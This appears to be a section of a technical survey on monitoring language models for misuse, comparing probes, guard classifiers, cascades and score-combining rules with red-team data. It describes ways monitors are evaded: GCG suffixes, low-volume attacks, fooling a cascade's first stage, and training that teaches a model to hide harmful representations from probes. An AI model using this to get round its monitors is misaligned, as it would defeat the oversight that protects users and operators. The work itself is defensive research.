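An attack that fools a guard can also evade a test for distribution shift. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with GCG strings that had changed the DeBERTa safety classifier's label to safe, fed them into streams of prompts, and ran a KS test on the classifier's scores. The test missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, even though the attack had targeted only the classifier.

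The test failed because the attack pushed scores down to about 0.01, where harmless prompts also score, so the old and new distributions looked alike. In Leong's main experiment, streams of GCG prompts had always raised an alarm eventually, but he hadn't limited those streams to successful attacks. An evaluation that includes failed attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well a drift monitor detects successful ones.

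The 40 runs reuse the same 22 prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate. In the surviving copy of the data, the program had also cut off four of the prompts before the GCG string, and DeBERTa scored those four between 0.75 and 1.00. Four prompts in 22 would produce a gap of only about 0.18 in the KS statistic, below the threshold of 0.292 in one of his other tests. Even these visible failures might therefore not have raised an alarm.

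DeBERTa's embeddings may have kept evidence of the attack that was missing from its scores. When Leong estimated density ratios for a larger set of GCG prompts, 92.7% of the weights on old prompts fell to the minimum, which means the embeddings of old and new prompts were almost perfectly separable. Chance doesn't explain this, because none of DeBERTa's weights fell to the minimum in his test with no shift. The embeddings of paraphrased harmful requests overlapped more with the old ones, which suggests the GCG strings made the prompts unusual. This result also comes from recorded prompts, and an attacker who knew the operator was watching embeddings could try to keep those ordinary too.

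An attacker can also avoid a window test by sending few prompts. Leong simulated an adaptive attacker that gradually raised the share of harmful paraphrases in DeBERTa's traffic. At a final share of 15%, the KS test detected 33% to 57% of the streams, depending on the threshold. At 20% it detected 67% to 87%, and at 30% it detected all of them. One person's prompts would make up far less than 15% of a busy service's traffic.

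### When training rewards low monitor scores

Training can do more than any prompt to weaken the argument that an attack must leave a trace. A probe's weights stay fixed while training changes the policy model, so the model could still be able to do a harmful task but represent it in directions the probe doesn't measure. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* covers research showing that models can learn to evade activation probes.

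Training could teach a model to evade its monitor without anyone intending it. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but they say it is still an open question whether probes are robust to a model that tries to evade monitoring, particularly if training optimises against those scores. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and has a separate section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade it.

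The same training pressure can affect monitors in every other space. Rewarding low guard scores could produce harmful responses that the guard misclassifies as safe, and rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could remove evidence of harmful behaviour without changing the behaviour. Monitoring outputs has one advantage, because a harmful action still has to take place, but training could favour actions whose harm the monitor doesn't detect.

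A developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor's scores out of training and using that monitor only to check the result. Retraining a probe on the finished model may also recover information that has moved. Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all the performance they had lost after ordinary fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning did not reward evasion. Even a monitor whose scores never enter the reward loses some independence if developers repeatedly discard the models it flags and keep those it passes, because they are still selecting for low scores, though more slowly.

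## Watching several spaces at once

An operator can monitor several representations at once. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested systems that pair an activation probe with a language model that reads the text. The operator then needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision, and that rule largely determines whether an extra monitor adds detections or just false alarms.

### Any alarm, or a sum of scores

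The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever any monitor does. Suppose three monitors each flag 1% of safe conversations. Together they flag 1% if they all make the same mistakes, 3% if no two flag the same conversation, and 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% if their mistakes are independent. To keep the total at 1% whatever the overlap, the operator has to limit each monitor to flagging 0.33% of safe conversations, and each then catches fewer harmful conversations. If each monitor catches 70% of harmful conversations, the three together catch between 70% and 100%, or 97.3% if their misses are independent.

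Another rule is to convert each monitor's probability p to a *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), and set one threshold on a weighted sum of the logits. If the monitors' scores are independent among harmful conversations and among safe ones, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and no other rule does better. A sum can flag a conversation that every monitor scores as only mildly suspicious.

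Which rule works better depends on how many monitors respond to the harm. Suppose each score follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are independent, and harm raises a monitor's score by 3 if it responds at all. With the total false positive rate held at 1%, the rules catch these shares of harmful conversations:

| | One responding monitor alone | Any of three | Equal sum of three |
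|---|---|---|---|
| All three respond | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| Only one responds | 75% | 62% | 28% |

When only one monitor responds to a harm, the other two add noise, and the sum does much worse than that monitor alone. An operator could give that monitor more weight, but only after seeing examples of the harm. For unforeseen harm, the any-alarm rule is safer because its performance drops less when most of the monitors don't respond.

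### Cascades

A *cascade* runs a cheap monitor on everything and a costly one only on the cases that the cheap one selects. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost per conversation as

C = C₁ + f C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second. They ignore harmful conversations because these are such a small part of real traffic.

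If an alarm requires both stages to agree, the cascade can't catch anything its first stage missed, however good the second stage is. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful conversations and the second would catch 95% on its own, the cascade catches between 85% and 90%, or 85.5% if their misses are independent. Operators therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there, since each one only uses some extra computation.

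A cascade can still outperform its stronger stage. For example, the second stage might catch 75% of harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, like the Gaussian monitors above, while the first stage passes on 98% of harmful conversations and 10% of safe ones. If the two make independent mistakes, the second stage can flag 10% of the safe conversations it receives and the overall false positive rate is still 1%. At that looser threshold, it would catch 96% of the harmful conversations it receives, so the cascade would catch 94% of all harmful conversations. But if the first stage passes on exactly the safe conversations that the second would have flagged anyway, the threshold can't be loosened and the gain disappears.

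Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that, on prompts about biological weapons, a cascade at some settings slightly outperformed its strongest classifier running alone. They attribute the gain to uncorrelated errors. The best first stages, a probe with a moving average and a retrained last layer, cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. They warn that these results may not hold against an attacker, who could bypass the strong classifier by making the weak first stage confident that a prompt is safe. They didn't test attacks aimed at the cascade.

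The second stage can also fail silently if the operator sets its token limit too low. Leong asked three reasoning models to score 100 prompts each, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. All 300 replies came back empty because the models' hidden reasoning had used up the limit. A cascade that treated an empty reply as "safe" would then clear everything its first stage had escalated. With a limit of 500 tokens, 299 of the 300 replies were valid. For half of its replies to be valid, one of the models, o3, needed about 2.5 times as many tokens on attack prompts as on simple harmless ones, so a limit that works on ordinary traffic may fail on attacks.

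### The Gemini cascade

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lets the probe decide clear cases in either direction. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, the prompt passes
- if the score is at least τ₂, the cascade raises an alarm
- if the score lies between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro decides

Used alone, Flash had an overall error of 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. When the probe deferred to a language model on about 8% of cases, the combined error was lower than that of either one alone.

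The team also reports a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The two figures probably come from different settings, or else the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short.

Deferring more cases eventually raised the error again, as expected if Flash sometimes replaces a confident, correct probe prediction with a wrong one. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every cost, even though the team left out Pro's thinking tokens when calculating its cost. The cost saving is well established, but the improvement in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the team chose the best settings using the test data.

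The cascade also repeats the probe's confident mistakes. On its own, the probe missed about twice as many disguised requests as Flash. Flash can correct only the misses that scored above τ₁, and the overall error doesn't show how many did.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, is both a cascade and a weighted sum. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and that reads the request and response together. The system then decides on

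z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier,

where each z is a logit. The probe therefore still has slightly more than half the weight after it has escalated a case.

The team compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and they scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

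| Design | Compute, relative to the oldest | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

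Most of the final reduction in compute follows from how much each stage uses and how much traffic is escalated. In the cascade of two classifiers, the second stage uses three times as much compute as the first and receives about 10% of traffic, so the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates only 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

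Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% published for the first generation. The team's own version of that older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe may be why the final design refused more than those two, since in an earlier test it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

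Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. This was the lowest rate of the four, but the difference could be due to chance. At the oldest design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time even if the attempts were independent. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. So the results give good reason to think that the probe let the defence run on much less compute without an obvious loss of robustness, but only weak evidence that it made the defence stronger.

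Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that gets it to answer all eight questions in detail. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Finding no universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme therefore doesn't rule them out.

### When two guard models disagree

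An attack tuned to one guard may not affect another, and the gap between their scores then reveals the attack. Leong tested this by adding GCG strings, optimised against the DeBERTa classifier, to 100 harmful prompts. DeBERTa scored 49 of them as safe. Leong then ran a second classifier on those 49 and raised an alarm if the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs.

With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the alarm caught 37 of the 49 (75.5%). With Text-Moderation, it caught 46 (93.9%). Random strings of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm only 12.2% of the time, so it wasn't simply reacting to gibberish. When an alarm from either classifier was enough, the two together caught 48, and adding ShieldGemma caught no more.

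These thresholds allow about 5% false alarms for each classifier, and therefore up to 10% for two. Leong didn't tighten them to keep the total at 5%, so part of the gain from the second classifier comes from allowing more false alarms. Language models raised fewer. Leong had them score each prompt from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm if the score was at least 0.5 although DeBERTa's was lower. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 attacks and falsely flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts.

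Another test used GPT-4o mini as the first classifier and GPT-4.1 as the second. The disagreement alarm caught one of 50 harmful prompts (2%). Both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, so there was little disagreement to detect. The first model's own score would have blocked most of these prompts. The disagreement alarm detects evasion of one classifier rather than harm itself, so it can't replace either classifier's ordinary alarm.

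The dangerous case is a harmful prompt that both classifiers score as safe, since neither their ordinary alarms nor the disagreement alarm will catch it. In small tests on closely related versions of one model, attackers who knew both classifiers got past both on about half of the prompts that both had originally scored as harmful. When the attackers also tried to keep the two scores close together, they usually failed against one pair of classifiers and usually succeeded against another. Less similar classifiers might be harder to fool together. Leong found that none of 50 strings that had fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard, but nobody had optimised those strings against Llama Guard.

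### Different spaces or different models

All these designs benefit from monitors that make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each catch 75% of harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, with Gaussian scores as before, and the operator adds the scores. If the scores have correlation ρ, their sum averages 3√(2/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations higher for harmful conversations than for harmless ones.

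| Correlation between the two scores | Harmful conversations caught by the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 77% |

The operator has to measure ρ separately for harmful and safe conversations. If the two are mixed, any pair of good monitors will look highly correlated because both respond to harm.

Monitors in different spaces seem likely to be less correlated than monitors in the same space. The best evidence comes from an experiment Cunningham and colleagues ran while developing their system. Using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, they compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one built from Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier allowed substantially fewer successful attacks than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though the smaller one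 takes far more compute to run than the probe. The two text classifiers also ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did.

However, the probe differed from the text classifiers in more than the space it watched. It read a different model, and it was trained on another classifier's graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The two text classifiers were closely related models with the same training. A text classifier from another developer, trained on other data, might have complemented the Haiku classifier as well as the probe did.

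Other experiments gave mixed results. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, activations alone caught 50.0%, word statistics alone caught less, and the two together caught 64.2%. For predicting refusals, activations alone did as well as the two together. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe did better on long agent sessions and text monitors did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. This suggests complementary strengths, but they didn't report results for a combination. On the MOOD benchmark, adding perplexity to a guard that already had a Mahalanobis detector raised average recall by less than a point.

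Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, give a counterexample. They asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for instance, harassment. They then trained a small classifier on both a probe's reading of the activations at the end of the question and how strongly the model favored "Yes" or "No". The classifier did no better than the better of the two signals alone. This makes sense because the model computes its answer from those same activations, so monitors that read different spaces can still depend on the same model's judgment.

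Conversely, two monitors can read the same text and make quite different mistakes. In Leong's test, Text-Moderation shared DeBERTa's architecture and size, yet it caught more of the attacks on DeBERTa than Llama Guard did. Across all pairs, Leong found no clear advantage for classifiers from different families, but four classifiers are too few to rule one out. The second classifier in a pair seems to have helped because the attacker had optimised against only the first.

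The studies here don't test whether adding a second space helps more than adding a second model. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a probe on the policy model and text classifiers from two unrelated families, all with the same labels. They could then compare the probe and one classifier with the two classifiers together, at the same total false positive rate and with the same amount of compute, first on recorded conversations and then against attackers who know both monitors in the pair.

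An operator with labelled harmful conversations can check whether two monitors complement each other by running the second on the conversations the first misses. If the second catches 80% of all harmful conversations and also about 80% of those misses, the two monitors' errors are close to independent. If it catches only 10% of the misses, it adds little, whichever space it reads.
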